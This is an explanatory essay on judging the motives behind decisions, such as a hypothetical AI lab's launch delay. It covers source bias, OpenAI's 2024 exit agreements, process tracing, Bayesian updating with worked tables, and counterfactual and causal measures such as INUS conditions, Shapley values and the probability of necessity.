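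Taking sides also biases how people explain motives. Adam Waytz, Liane Young and Jeremy Ginges (2014) asked Israelis, Palestinians, and American Democrats and Republicans why each side in their conflict acted as it did. People said that their own side acted more out of love for its members than hatred of its opponents, and that the other side acted more out of hatred than love. Offering the Americans money for accurate answers about the other party reduced the bias. A boardroom quarrel is milder than these conflicts, but its witnesses have often taken sides too. When an ally of a dismissed executive says that the directors acted out of malice, or a director says that the executive wanted only power, some of this bias is likely even if the speaker is sincere.

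Someone who claims that Marram delayed its model because of the servers therefore needs evidence, just as someone who credits the tests does. The cynical explanation can seem to need less, because any decent act is easy to reinterpret as self-interested. Even a costly delay can be explained as good publicity. Ylikoski describes research by Clayton Critcher and Dunning finding that people usually take selfish behaviour at face value but look for hidden selfishness in apparently unselfish behaviour. An explanation that would fit any conduct can't show why Marram delayed.

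### Which reasons an organization accepts

People also choose reasons that those around them will accept. In a 1940 article, the sociologist C. Wright Mills called a group's accepted reasons its *vocabulary of motive*. He gave the example of a medieval monk who wrote that he had fed a poor but pretty woman for the glory of God. Mills thought modern readers suspect a sexual motive because such motives are prominent in their own vocabulary. Readers who automatically assume that a lab's talk of safety is really about money may be doing the same thing.

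A lab with a mission to make AI safe gives its staff a ready vocabulary for explaining decisions. Marram's chief executive might say "safety work" because she means it, because Marram describes every delay that way, or because she knows that nobody will object. We can't tell from the phrase alone whether the reason is sincerity, habit or strategy. If Marram had used the same phrase for a late billing system, habit would be more likely. If she also talked about the tests in private to people who would have preferred to hear about servers, that would be some evidence of sincerity. Drafts in which she first tried three other explanations would suggest strategy.

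Mills thought these vocabularies can affect what people do, because people consider in advance how they could explain an action. Suppose the chief executive wanted to postpone the launch out of spite, but would not have dared without a respectable explanation, which the bad test results provided. The results were an enabling condition of the delay, and even a but-for cause, but the announcement would still be a pretext because they were not an operative reason.

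People can also give a selfish reason because it is more acceptable than their real one. Ylikoski discusses Miller's theory that people in many settings expect self-interest and distrust other motives, so someone who wants to help may say that helping is fun or good for her reputation. Likewise, a manager who is frightened by a model might tell investors that a delay will protect the brand. An investigator who assumes that commercial reasons are always sincere would mistake her fear for a commercial motive.

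### People who could not speak freely

Some people who know why a decision was made never explain it, and OpenAI's exit agreements show how a company can help keep them quiet. In May 2024, the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company. Even acknowledging the agreement broke it, according to Vox reporter Kelsey Piper (quoted in Willison, 2024). Employees who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all the equity they had already earned, which was likely worth millions of dollars.

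Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes him saying he was embarrassed by the provision and "did not know this was happening". Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI broad power over that equity. The signature shows that Altman had the chance to know about those powers, but executives sign many documents they haven't read. Even if OpenAI never used the provision, as he claimed, the threat of it could have silenced people.

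Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that on 23 May OpenAI told former employees it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also released most of them from the ban on criticizing the company, except those whose agreements included a promise by the company not to criticize them.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, had already refused to sign. *OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, reproduces his statement that he and his wife expected to lose his equity and decided that his freedom to criticize the company was worth more. His willingness to give up so much money is good evidence that he sincerely wanted to be able to speak. It does not show that he was right about why OpenAI made its decisions, many of which he did not witness.

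Some restrictions remained after the release from the ban. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind said in an open letter that confidentiality agreements still prevented them from voicing their concerns. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) noted how few details they gave. Kokotajlo's one specific complaint in the accompanying New York Times article was that "some employees believed" Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer suggested that the agreements might explain why the charges seemed thin, but some signatories may also have had no particular incident to report. One of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, said he had nothing he wanted to warn about at his current or former employers and had signed because he thought employees should have the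 right to warn.

Pressure can also lead people to sign statements they otherwise wouldn't. In November 2023, most of OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned, but thezvi argues that some probably signed to protect themselves, which makes the number of signatures a poor measure of what staff believed.

How much an investigator can learn from a former employee's silence depends on whether she was free to speak. If she had signed the exit agreement and said nothing critical before May 2024, her silence is barely evidence that she had no criticisms. If she was released and still says nothing, the agreement no longer explains her silence, but she may have confidential information, shares in the company or friends who work there. Her private messages from before she left would be more informative than her silence in either case.

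## How does process tracing choose between rival explanations?

After judging how far to trust each source, an investigator still has to decide which explanation the evidence supports. Political scientists often do this by *process tracing*, which means comparing rival explanations of a single case against evidence about how it unfolded, such as who knew what, the order of events and what people wrote at the time.

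At Marram, an investigator would start by writing down the rival explanations. Perhaps the chief executive delayed the launch only because of the worrying test results ("safety alone"), or only because of the shortage of servers ("servers alone"). The investigator would then work out what to expect under each. Under safety alone, someone probably briefed the chief executive on the results before 18 May, engineers began work on a fix after the announcement, and the model stayed unreleased until the results improved. Under servers alone, the chief executive probably pressed the supplier for a new delivery date, the engineers carried on as before, and the release followed the delivery. The investigator would look for all of this evidence, including any that counts against the explanation she likes best, and revise her confidence in each explanation.

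Expectations are useful only where they differ between the rival explanations. Marram would probably have announced "safety work" under either explanation, so the investigator learns almost nothing from the announcement.

### Four tests

In 1997, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera distinguished four tests by how much passing supports an explanation and how much failing weakens it. The examples below test whether safety alone explains the decision, with servers alone as the rival explanation.

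A *straw in the wind* is weak evidence either way. Suppose the chief executive gave a speech in March about AI and hacking. Executives who later delay a model for safety give such speeches, but so do many other executives.

An explanation must pass a *hoop test* to remain possible, but passing is only weak evidence that it is correct. For example, the test results can't have influenced the chief executive's decision if she hadn't seen them by 18 May, but she might have seen them and ignored them.

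A *smoking gun* is evidence that strongly supports an explanation if found but barely weakens it if missing. For example, the chief executive might have written privately to her finance director on 17 May that she would hold the model back even if the servers arrived the next day. She would be unlikely to write this if she cared only about servers, but she could easily believe it and never write it down.

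A *doubly decisive* test strongly supports an explanation that passes and strongly undermines one that fails. Suppose another supplier offers replacement servers the day after the announcement. The chief executive would almost certainly keep the delay if safety were her only reason for it, and would almost certainly drop it if her only reason were a lack of servers.

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of a piece of evidence under one explanation divided by its probability under a rival. A ratio of 1 means the evidence doesn't help choose between them, and a ratio below 1 means it favours the rival. The probabilities in this table are invented.

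| Evidence | Probability under safety alone | Probability under servers alone | Ratio if found | Ratio if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech about hacking (straw in the wind) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Record that she had seen the results (hoop) | 0.95 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Private message (smoking gun) | 0.2 | 0.01 | 20 | 0.81 |
| Delay kept despite new servers (doubly decisive) | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 0.05 |

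The four names thus describe ranges on one continuous scale. If the private message were more ambiguous, its likelihood ratio might fall from 20 to 2, and at some point people would stop calling it a smoking gun. Tasha Fairfield, a political scientist, and Andrew Charman, a physicist, would drop the names. In *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing* (2017), they point out that one published illustration of a smoking gun has a likelihood ratio of only 4.

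The names also obscure that a ratio depends on the rival explanation. If the chief executive keeps the delay after being offered new servers, that is strong evidence against the explanation that she only wanted servers. But she would also have kept it if she only wanted to humiliate the head of product, so the same evidence doesn't help us choose between safety and the feud.

### Updating with Bayes' rule

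An investigator can combine pieces of evidence with *Bayes' rule*, a theorem of probability. In its odds form, it is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

In symbols, for explanations A and B and evidence E:

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | B)]

Here P(E | A) is the probability of E if A is true. An investigator's confidence in an explanation before she considers the evidence is her *prior*, and her confidence afterwards is her *posterior*. If she initially thinks safety alone and servers alone are equally likely, a message with a ratio of 20 makes the odds 20 to 1 in favour of safety. If her initial odds are 10 to 1 against safety, the same message makes them only 2 to 1 in favour.

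The delay at Marram shows how this works with three explanations. The third, "both needed", is that the chief executive would have shipped on time if either the test results had been clean or the servers had been on their way. The investigator finds a memo from early May in which the head of security warns the chief executive about the results. She also learns that the servers arrived on 25 June and that Marram released the model four days later, although the test results had not changed.

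The investigator judges the memo more probable if the results mattered to the decision. The release is very surprising if safety alone explained the decision, since nothing about the model's safety had changed. It is much less surprising if both motives were necessary, because one of them had gone. All the numbers are invented.

| Explanation | Prior | Probability of the memo | Probability of the release | Product | Posterior |
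|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety alone | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.0105 | 6% |
| Servers alone | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.036 | 19% |
| Both needed | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 75% |

She divides each product by their sum, 0.1865, to get the posteriors. The odds form gives the same result. For "both needed" against "servers alone", the prior odds are 0.4/0.3, the memo's likelihood ratio is 0.7/0.2 and the release's is 0.5/0.6, which multiply to about 3.9. "Safety alone" still had a probability of 38% after the memo, and the release then nearly eliminated it.

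Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the two pieces of evidence are *independent* under each explanation. For instance, if only the servers mattered, learning about the memo must not change the probability of the early release.

The conclusion also depends heavily on some of the inputs. The results had looked bad since April, and a conscientious head of security might have written the memo whatever the chief executive cared about. If so, the memo's probability under the servers-alone explanation should be 0.7 instead of 0.2. That change raises the probability of the servers-alone explanation from 19% to 46% and lowers that of the both-needed explanation from 75% to 51%. The investigator should therefore find out whether Marram's head of security writes such a memo for every launch before relying on this one.

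The percentages also assume that one of the three explanations is correct. Those three don't include the feud or overdetermination, but the early release counts against overdetermination about as strongly as it does against safety alone, since the bad results would still have been enough to keep the model back after the servers came.

### Why mixed motives need their own entry

The claims that safety mattered and that servers mattered can both be true, so evidence for one need not be evidence against the other. In a 2021 article, the political scientist Sherry Zaks argued that Bayesian process tracing handles such cases badly, because researchers' hypotheses often amount to "this matters, too".

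Rival explanations have to exclude one another, but the people or motives in them can overlap. *Understanding Bayesianism*, a reply by Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021), gives the example of a murder with two suspects. Adam may have killed the victim alone, Bertrand may have done so alone, or Bertrand may have lured the victim to the scene, where Adam did the killing. Each suspect is guilty in two of these stories, but only one of the stories can be true.

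Leaving out the possibility that two suspects acted together can make a detective confident in the wrong explanation. Suppose Adam and Bertrand are suspects in a murder. Receipts place Bertrand at a restaurant in another part of the area that night, but he had left the victim a voicemail asking for a delivery of documents near the scene. *Return to the Scene of the Crime* (Zaks 2022) works through this example and adds a witness who saw Adam's car nearby. With equal priors, the paper's numbers make Adam alone 91 times as probable as Bertrand alone, so a detective who considered only those two explanations would be about 99% sure that Adam had acted alone. But a plot between the two men is 12 times as probable as Adam acting alone, because it explains both the receipts and the voicemail. Including it lowers the probability that Adam acted alone to about 8%.

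The same thing happens at Marram if the investigator leaves out "both needed". If she gives the other two explanations equal priors, the memo and the release make "servers alone" 77% probable, compared with 19% in the table. She would conclude that the safety announcement was probably a pretext, even though her evidence fits a mixture of motives better.

The explanation that both motives mattered is still too vague, because nobody can say how probable a given memo would be if it were true. Bennett and colleagues show how to make such an explanation more specific, using the example of rebellions, which scholars have attributed to greed and to grievance. Each motive might add independently to the chance of a rebellion, or greedy leaders might exploit their followers' grievances. Similar exploitation could occur in a lab if employees sincerely feared a model and an executive used their fear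 to weaken a rival. The investigator would then expect the employees' private messages to be about the model and the executive's to be about the rival.

Fairfield and Charman suggest another way to divide two motives, into five explanations that range from "predominantly" one to "predominantly" the other. They admit that words like "predominantly" and "mostly" need sharper definitions. "Both needed" is easier to test, because it clearly implies that the decision should change when either reason disappears.

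Zaks also worried that the number of comparisons would grow rapidly as explanations were added. Bennett (2022) answers in *A Seminal Achievement* that each new explanation needs only one extra comparison per piece of evidence. If you know how many peanuts balance a watermelon and how many balance a cantaloupe, you don't have to weigh the melons against each other.

### A reanalysis of a Chilean tax reform

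Fairfield and Charman did what they describe as the first exercise of this kind on a published case study, Fairfield's own work on Chile. In 2005, after years of resistance, Chile's right-wing opposition, which had a senate majority, voted to abolish a tax break for shareholders in the richest 0.5%. Fairfield's explanation was that the president had publicly challenged the opposition during an election campaign dominated by inequality, and that the opposition feared losing votes if it refused.

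They compared this explanation with three rivals: that Chile's stable institutions encourage compromise, that parties follow the interests of the median voter, and that the opposition's wealthy supporters no longer cared much about the tax break. They estimated how probable each of six pieces of evidence would be under each of the four explanations.

How much a statement counted as evidence depended on what the speaker had to gain. The former president and a finance official both credited the president's challenge. Fairfield and Charman put the probability of these statements at 60% if that explanation was true and 6% under each rival, because the government would have liked to tell that story anyway. An opposition legislator admitted that his side had reluctantly accepted the reform to protect its presidential candidate. Fairfield and Charman gave such an embarrassing admission a probability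 of only 5% if the explanation was true, but considered it about a thousand times less probable under the rivals. The admission was therefore much stronger evidence than the president's statement, even though it was less likely to be made. Another legislator said only that the candidate had agreed with the proposal. They judged this about equally probable under all four explanations, so it didn't help them choose between them.

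With equal priors, the closest rival ended up with a probability of about three in a trillion. If a sceptical reader began by thinking Fairfield's explanation 100,000 times less probable than each rival, the closest rival's probability would still fall to about three in ten million.

These numbers are much less reliable than they look. When Fairfield and Charman took the evidence in a different order, which should make no difference, some of their combined probabilities at first differed by several orders of magnitude. They then adjusted both sets of estimates until the two matched. The final estimates are therefore consistent, but their agreement is not independent evidence that they are accurate.

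They also tested the effect of weaker evidence by cutting most of the likelihood ratios by a factor of 50. A reader who started at about 11,000 to 1 against Fairfield's explanation would then end up undecided between it and the median-voter explanation, so their sceptic, who started at 100,000 to 1 against it, would still reject it.

More importantly for mixed motives, they assumed that only one of the four mechanisms was at work. They acknowledged that the president's challenge might have succeeded partly because the wealthy had less to lose by then, but did not add this as a fifth explanation. Their near-certainty is about which single motive fits best, so the opposition may still have had more than one.

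### Invented numbers

Critics object that numbers like these are made up. Fairfield and Charman largely concede this, writing that social scientists have no clear procedure for turning interviews and documents into precise probabilities, and that numbers may hide vagueness behind "false precision". Giving a range instead of a single number still requires guessing where the range begins and ends.

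Zaks's rejoinder shows how much a conclusion can depend on one guess. She had followed Bennett and colleagues in treating Bertrand's voicemail as much more probable if he had an accomplice than if he acted alone. The reasoning was that a lone killer would be foolish to leave such a trail, but she could not see why leaving it would be less foolish with an accomplice. If the voicemail were equally improbable either way, the plot would be only twice as probable as Adam acting alone, rather than 12 times as probable.

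Doing without numbers didn't solve the problem either. Zaks expected a verbal version to be more intuitive, but she became more sceptical of it because she could not tell how to carry a verbal ranking from one piece of evidence to the next.

The defenders reply that investigators make these judgements anyway, and that using numbers makes the judgements visible. Two people who disagree about Marram might find that they differ only on whether the head of security would have written the memo regardless, which they can then check. Fairfield and Charman think the method is most valuable for locating such disagreements and for training intuition. Bennett adds that nobody has proposed writing up every piece of evidence formally. Fairfield and Charman's appendix on Chile was longer than Fairfield's original article, even though the article also covered three other cases.

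Alan Jacobs, a political scientist who reviewed Fairfield and Charman's later book in the same symposium as Bennett, thinks formal analysis helps most when the evidence conflicts, because ordinary case studies have no principled way to weigh one piece against another. But Fairfield and Charman had warned that in these cases small changes to the numbers can reverse the conclusion. Evidence about motives usually conflicts, so an investigator should vary her numbers and report which changes would alter her answer. At Marram, she could defend "probably both, unless the memo was routine" much more easily than "75%".

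The same complaint applies to the priors. Fairfield and Charman suggest starting with equal priors, trying several sets, or reporting only the likelihood ratios so that readers can supply their own. Sirus Bouchat, another reviewer in the symposium, objected that researchers who use equal priors claim an ignorance that an experienced researcher doesn't have. Trying several sets at least shows whether the choice of priors affects the conclusion.

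### Evidence that overlaps

Investigators can also count the same evidence more than once. If one director's story has a likelihood ratio of 3, an investigator who treats three newspaper reports of it as independent will get a combined ratio of 27 instead of 3. To avoid this, Fairfield and Charman ask how probable each new piece of evidence is given both the explanation and the evidence already considered. They treated the statements by Chile's former president and his finance official as a single piece of evidence, because the two had presumably discussed the reform and would share a view of it.

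This is correct in principle but hard to do. Suppose the Marram memo also said that the new servers would allow the company to monitor customers for hacking attempts. The release after the servers arrived would then be likely even if safety were the only motive. If its probability under that explanation were 0.6 instead of 0.05, and nothing else changed, the probability that safety was the only motive would rise from 6% to 42%. An investigator who estimated the probabilities of the memo and the release separately would miss this.

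### Explanations fitted afterwards

An investigator might think of "both needed" only after learning about the early release, and then cite the release as evidence for it. Fairfield and Charman (2018), in *The Bayesian Foundations of Iterative Research in Qualitative Social Science*, answer the objection that this is cheating by arguing that Bayes' rule cannot count a fact twice, since "X and X" is logically the same as "X". Bennett and colleagues recommend that she add the new explanation to the list, set new priors based on what she knew before she saw the evidence, and reassess all the evidence. She has to reassess the memo too, because knowing that it favoured safety over servers doesn't tell her how either compares with the new explanation.

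That answers the logical objection, but the psychological one remains. If an investigator invented an explanation to fit what she already knew, it is hard for her to say honestly what prior she would have given it. An elaborate story can always fit perfectly. For example, the chief executive might have had a secret agreement to release the model exactly four days after the delivery, but that story should have had a tiny prior. Bennett and colleagues recommend testing simple explanations before complicated ones. The investigator can also use the new explanation to predict something she hasn't looked at yet. If both reasons were needed, Marram's planning documents from May might include a plan to launch with limited capacity if the test results improved.

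### Documents nobody has found

A missing document counts against an explanation only if the investigator would probably have found it if the explanation were true. In the table of four tests, failing to find a record that the chief executive had seen the results gave a likelihood ratio of 0.1, or 10 to 1 against safety alone. That ratio assumed nearly complete records. If only a fifth of Marram's records survive, whatever their content, the chance of finding this one falls from 0.95 to 0.19 under safety alone and from 0.5 to 0.1 under servers alone. The ratio for not finding it becomes 0.81/0.9, or 0.9, so its absence barely counts against safety alone.

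Records often go missing for a reason, though. A company in a dispute may release the messages that support its account and withhold the rest. Fairfield and Charman treat interview evidence as "this person said X", not as X itself, and ask how probable it is that the person would say so under each explanation. Likewise, if Marram publishes the security memo, the investigator should ask how probable it is that the company would publish it under each explanation. A company that had delayed for lack of servers would be at least as eager to publish it as one that had delayed for safety. The investigator would learn more from a message that Marram had tried to withhold and a court had forced it to hand over.

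## Can counterfactuals show how much each motive mattered?

Marram's investigator concluded that it probably took both the test results and the shortage of servers for the chief executive to postpone the launch. Her readers may still ask how much of the decision was about safety, and may expect a percentage. To answer, she has to compare what happened with what would have happened if, for example, the tests had gone well that spring. A claim about what would have happened under different conditions is a *counterfactual*.

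### Removing one factor at a time

Max Weber set out the basic method in a 1906 essay about the historian Eduard Meyer. Meyer had written that Bismarck's decision led to the war of 1866 between Prussia and Austria, but that nobody could say whether the war would have come without it and there was no point in asking. Weber replied that Meyer answered such questions himself. In March 1848, two shots outside the royal castle in Berlin set off street fighting. Meyer thought it didn't matter who fired them, because even without the shots, any accident would have started the fighting.

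In Weber's method, the historian first decides which feature of the outcome to explain. She then imagines that one factor was absent or different, keeping the other circumstances the same, and uses what she knows about the situation and how people usually behave to judge what would probably have followed. The factor mattered if a different outcome was likely. Weber thought that these judgements come in degrees but that historians can't put numbers on them.

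Weber applied the method to motives too. He imagined a mother who slaps her child and then tells her husband that she wouldn't have done it if she hadn't just quarrelled with the cook. Her excuse rests on a counterfactual, which she supports by saying he knows she isn't usually like that. She remembers more about her state of mind than her husband could know, but she still has to compare the slap with her usual behaviour. Similarly, if Marram's chief executive says that she needed the bad results to justify a delay, she implies that she would have shipped if the tests had gone well, and other people can look for evidence about that.

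### Disciplined counterfactuals

Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, argues that without an experiment, one can test a causal claim only by comparing actual cases or by imagining the same case without the cause. No other company was in Marram's position on 18 May, so the investigator has to rely mainly on the second method. In 1996, the political scientists Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six criteria for judging such imagined cases. Levy (2015) revised them in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*.

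A counterfactual first needs to specify what would have been different, because "without the bad test results" could mean that the model was harmless, that nobody tested it, or that the results never reached the chief executive. Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, illustrates the problem with his breakfast. If he had run out of oatmeal because he hadn't been shopping, he would have had no bread either. If his children had eaten the oatmeal, he would have eaten bread instead. He recommends imagining a change that removes only the oatmeal.

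Tetlock and Belkin also ask that the imagined change rewrite as little history as possible. Levy contrasts two examples. A few disputed ballots in Florida could have made Al Gore president in 2000, so it is reasonable to ask whether Gore would have invaded Iraq. It is much harder to ask whether a democratic Soviet Union would have avoided the Cold War, because whatever made it democratic would have changed much else. When the question is about a motive, the smaller change is usually to a belief. An investigator can imagine that Marram's chief executive received clean test results. If she imagines a chief executive who never cared about hacking, she may also have to imagine a different career, staff and company.

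But some far-fetched counterfactuals are true. Virmajoki argues that if changing one thing would have changed another, the first helps explain the second, however unlikely the change was. He keeps the rule against far-fetched counterfactuals mainly as practical advice, because historians have few real cases to compare them with.

The imagined change must also be compatible with the other facts the argument uses, a requirement philosophers call *cotenability*. Suppose the investigator asks what would have happened if the servers had been on time and the tests had still been bad. She then learns that Marram ordered the servers late because its purchasing team had seen the results and expected a delay. For the servers to have been on time, the team would have had to be unaware of the results or expect the launch to go ahead anyway, and either difference might have changed what the chief executive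 heard.

Fearon argues that whether an event had to happen is irrelevant to whether it caused something else. Objecting that the servers could not have been on time is therefore not enough. A critic has to show that having them on time would also have changed some other fact that affected the outcome. Fearon expects specific decisions to pass this test more easily than large forces such as nationalism.

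The investigator should then state the principle that connects the imagined change to its result. Her principle might be that this chief executive ships on time unless something serious goes wrong. Tetlock and Belkin want such principles to fit established theories and statistics and to have testable implications. Levy notes that political science has few established laws, and accepts narrower generalizations as well as documents that record what leaders planned to do in various circumstances. If Marram had shipped its last three products on schedule despite minor faults, that would support the investigator's principle. A fourth product that shipped late for no clear reason would count against it, but Virmajoki warns that a prediction may fail because some other assumption is wrong.

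Counterfactuals also get less reliable as they reach further ahead. If a story has five steps, and each has an invented probability of 0.8 once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a probability of only about 0.33. Also, if one event hadn't happened, another might have had the same effect. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, made this point about the 1965 Vietcong attack on the American base at Pleiku, which some people say caused the United States to escalate the Vietnam War. He compared such attacks to streetcars, because another would soon come along. Similarly, if the supplier's letter had never reached Marram, a second supplier might have written a week later. The first letter would then explain the date of the decision but not why there was a delay at all.

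### When removing a motive changes nothing

Even a careful counterfactual can mislead an investigator who defines a cause by the but-for test, because the test fails in cases of overdetermination and pre-emption. For example, if the chief executive postponed the launch out of spite before reading results that would have persuaded her to postpone it anyway, spite was not a but-for cause of the delay, even though it was the only motive she acted on.

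Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, offered a looser definition. Experts say that a short circuit caused a house fire, although it could not have done so without inflammable material nearby and the fire could have started in other ways. The short circuit was one part of a set of conditions that was together enough for a fire, and the rest of the set would not have been enough without it. Mackie called this an *INUS condition*, an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. In symbols, A is an INUS condition of P if, for some X and Y:

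P happens if and only if (A and X) or Y happens, where neither A nor X is sufficient for P alone

At Marram, P is the delay, A is the bad results, and X includes the chief executive's power to postpone a launch and the lack of a quick fix. Y covers every other route to a delay, including the late servers. The bad results and the late servers are each an INUS condition for the delay, even if the late servers would have been enough to cause it without the bad results. This fits the idea of a contributing cause.

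But Mackie thought that "A caused P" usually implies more, including that no other set of conditions that would have been enough without A was present. If the tests and the servers were each enough, this requirement rules out both as causes. Without it, both count as causes, but so do the results the chief executive hadn't read, since they too belonged to a set of conditions that would have been enough. Mackie acknowledged special cases. His later work analysed a cause as something "necessary in the circumstances", and *Notes on Chapter 1 of Mackie's The Cement of the Universe* points out that this has trouble with overdetermination too.

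Two computer scientists, Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, dealt with these cases by modelling the steps between a cause and its effect. In the simplest version of their definition of a cause, which Halpern published in 2015, an investigator changes the suspected cause and may hold some other facts as they actually were. If the outcome then changes, the suspected cause passes the main test.

Here is a model of the case in which spite came first. Each variable is 1 if its statement is true and 0 if it is false.

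- F: the chief executive is feuding with the head of product.
- R: the test results are bad.
- S: she decides to delay out of spite. S = F.
- T: she decides to delay because of the results. T = 1 if R = 1 and S = 0, and otherwise T = 0.
- D: Marram delays. D = 1 if S = 1 or T = 1.

In fact, F, R, S and D were 1 and T was 0. Setting F to 0 doesn't prevent the delay, because she would have read the results and acted on them, making T equal to 1. But she did not decide because of the results, so the investigator can hold T at its actual value of 0. Setting F to 0 then removes the delay, so the feud was a cause. Setting R to 0 never removes the delay, whichever other facts the investigator holds fixed, so the results were not a cause.

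More formally, suppose that X had the value *x* and that outcome E occurred. X = *x* is a cause of E if:

1. there is another value *x*′, and a set of other variables W, such that E would not have occurred if X had been *x*′ while every variable in W kept its actual value; and
2. X contains nothing superfluous, meaning that no smaller part of it passes the first test.

The definition handles overdetermination by letting X include several factors. If the tests and the servers were each enough reason for the delay, and both influenced the chief executive, changing only one would not remove the delay, but changing both would. The pair is therefore the cause, and each motive is part of it. An earlier version of the definition counts each motive as a cause by itself.

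The answer depends on how accurate the causal model is. The investigator needs evidence, such as a dated note, that the chief executive decided before reading the results. If the investigator leaves S and T out of the model and assumes only that either motive alone was enough, the case looks like ordinary overdetermination, and the unread results count as part of the cause.

### Why a percentage can be meaningless

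These definitions identify causes but don't measure their importance. Suppose the investigator could learn how likely a delay was under every combination of the two motives. The table gives made-up probabilities for two versions of Marram. In the *reinforcing* version, neither motive has much effect without the other. In the *redundant* version, either motive alone has as much effect as both together.

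| Motives present | Chance of a delay, reinforcing version | Chance of a delay, redundant version |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Tests only | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Servers only | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Using Weber's method, she would start from what happened, with both motives present, and remove one. In the reinforcing version, removing the tests lowers the chance of a delay from 0.9 to 0.3, a drop of 0.6, and removing the servers instead has the same effect. The two drops add up to 1.2, but removing both motives lowers the chance by only 0.8, so the drops cannot be shares of the total. In the redundant version, removing either motive alone has no effect, so the two drops add up to zero.

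A common way to produce shares that do add up is the *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the gains from cooperation. A motive's Shapley value is its average contribution when the motives are added one at a time, in every possible order. In the reinforcing version, the tests raise the chance by 0.2 if added first (from 0.1 to 0.3) and by 0.6 if added second (from 0.3 to 0.9), for an average of 0.4. In the redundant version, they raise it by 0.8 if added first and by nothing if added second, so the average is again 0.4. The servers also get 0.4 in both versions.

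The investigator could therefore report that safety accounted for half of the combined effect in either version. The arithmetic would be correct, but a reader could not learn from it what would have happened with clean tests. Marram would probably have shipped on time in one version and almost certainly have delayed anyway in the other. A director who hoped to prevent another delay by buying spare servers would also need to know which version was true. Because the two motives play identical roles within each version, any method that treats them alike and divides the whole effect between them has to give each of them half.

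A percentage makes sense when the effects of the motives add up. If the chance of a delay were 0.1 with neither motive, 0.5 with either alone and 0.9 with both, each motive would add 0.4 whether or not the other was present. "Half" would then describe both a motive's share of the increase and how much of the increase would disappear without it. An investigator who reports a percentage should be able to show that the motives worked roughly like this. Motives for a single yes-or-no decision often don't, because once one of them is enough, adding another makes little difference.

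She can report what would probably have happened without each motive and without both, instead of giving a percentage. For the reinforcing version, she could write: "Marram would probably have shipped on time if either the tests had been clean or the servers had arrived." For the redundant version, she could write: "Either problem would almost certainly have delayed the launch, and both influenced the chief executive." She would need separate evidence that both influenced the chief executive, since the table can't rule out pre-emption. She should also say how confident she is and what change she imagined. This is longer than "50% safety", but people who study real release decisions could check it against what companies did when only one of the problems was present.

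### The probability of necessity

There is still one useful number to calculate for each motive. Pearl defined the *probability of necessity* as the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without a factor, given that both the factor and the outcome did occur. Courts ask much the same question when they apply a but-for test. If X is 1 when the test results are bad, Y is 1 when Marram delays, and Y₀ is what Y would have been with clean results, then:

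probability of necessity = P(Y₀ = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1)

This looks back from a delay that has already happened, so it differs from the drop of 0.6. Of 100 companies like the reinforcing version of Marram, all with bad results and late servers, 90 would delay. If all 100 had clean results instead, 30 would delay. Assuming those 30 are among the 90, the other 60 delayed only because of the bad results. They make up 67% of the 90, or (0.9 − 0.3) / 0.9.

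The calculation depends on two assumptions. One is that the 0.3 describes what would happen to Marram if only its test results changed. If an investigator took the figure from other companies with clean results, and those companies were also better organized and had fewer other reasons to delay, the 0.3 would be too low for Marram and the 67% too high. Statisticians call this problem *confounding*.

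The other assumption, *monotonicity*, is that bad results never prevent a delay. They could prevent one if a chief executive shipped on time to avoid drawing attention to them. Without this assumption, up to 10 of the 30 companies that would delay with clean results could be among the 10 that actually shipped. If all 10 were, 70 of the 90 delays would have depended on the results. The probability of necessity could therefore be anywhere from 67% to 78%.

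The probability for the servers is also 67%. The two figures add up to more than 100%, so they are not shares either. For the two motives together, the probability is (0.9 − 0.1) / 0.9, or 89%. In the redundant version, the same assumptions give 0% for each motive alone and 89% for the pair. An investigator who reported only the separate figures would give the false impression that neither problem mattered.

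### Speculation and hindsight

Many historians have distrusted all counterfactual reasoning. A. J. P. Taylor wrote that historians should never speculate about what did not happen, and E. H. Carr dismissed counterfactuals as "parlour games". The usual reply is that nobody can discuss causes without them. A historian who says that a letter caused a delay implies that, barring some backup cause, the delay would have been less likely without the letter. Refusing to discuss that implication makes it harder to criticize. Fearon gives no firm answer on whether counterfactuals are a sound way to test causes, but since researchers rely on them anyway, he wants them to be explicit.

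Carr's more serious objection was that people invent whatever alternative suits them. Levy observes that scholars who emphasize chance and those who emphasize deep social forces often reach opposite conclusions about how the same event would otherwise have turned out. One protection is to argue against the convenient answer. The political scientist Frank Harvey examined Gore's beliefs, his likely advisers, public opinion and the failures of American intelligence, and concluded that Gore probably would have invaded Iraq, contrary to what many people assume. Critics dispute that conclusion, but they can say which part of the argument they reject.

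Tetlock and Belkin found it disturbing that every school of thought could produce its own favourite counterfactuals. Virmajoki prefers to map the different histories that rival theories allow. At Marram, the investigator could work out what would have happened if the tests had been clean, first assuming that the chief executive cared mostly about safety, then that she cared mostly about revenue. If the answer is the same either way, the dispute about her character doesn't matter for that question. Otherwise, the reader knows that the answer depends on which assumption is right.

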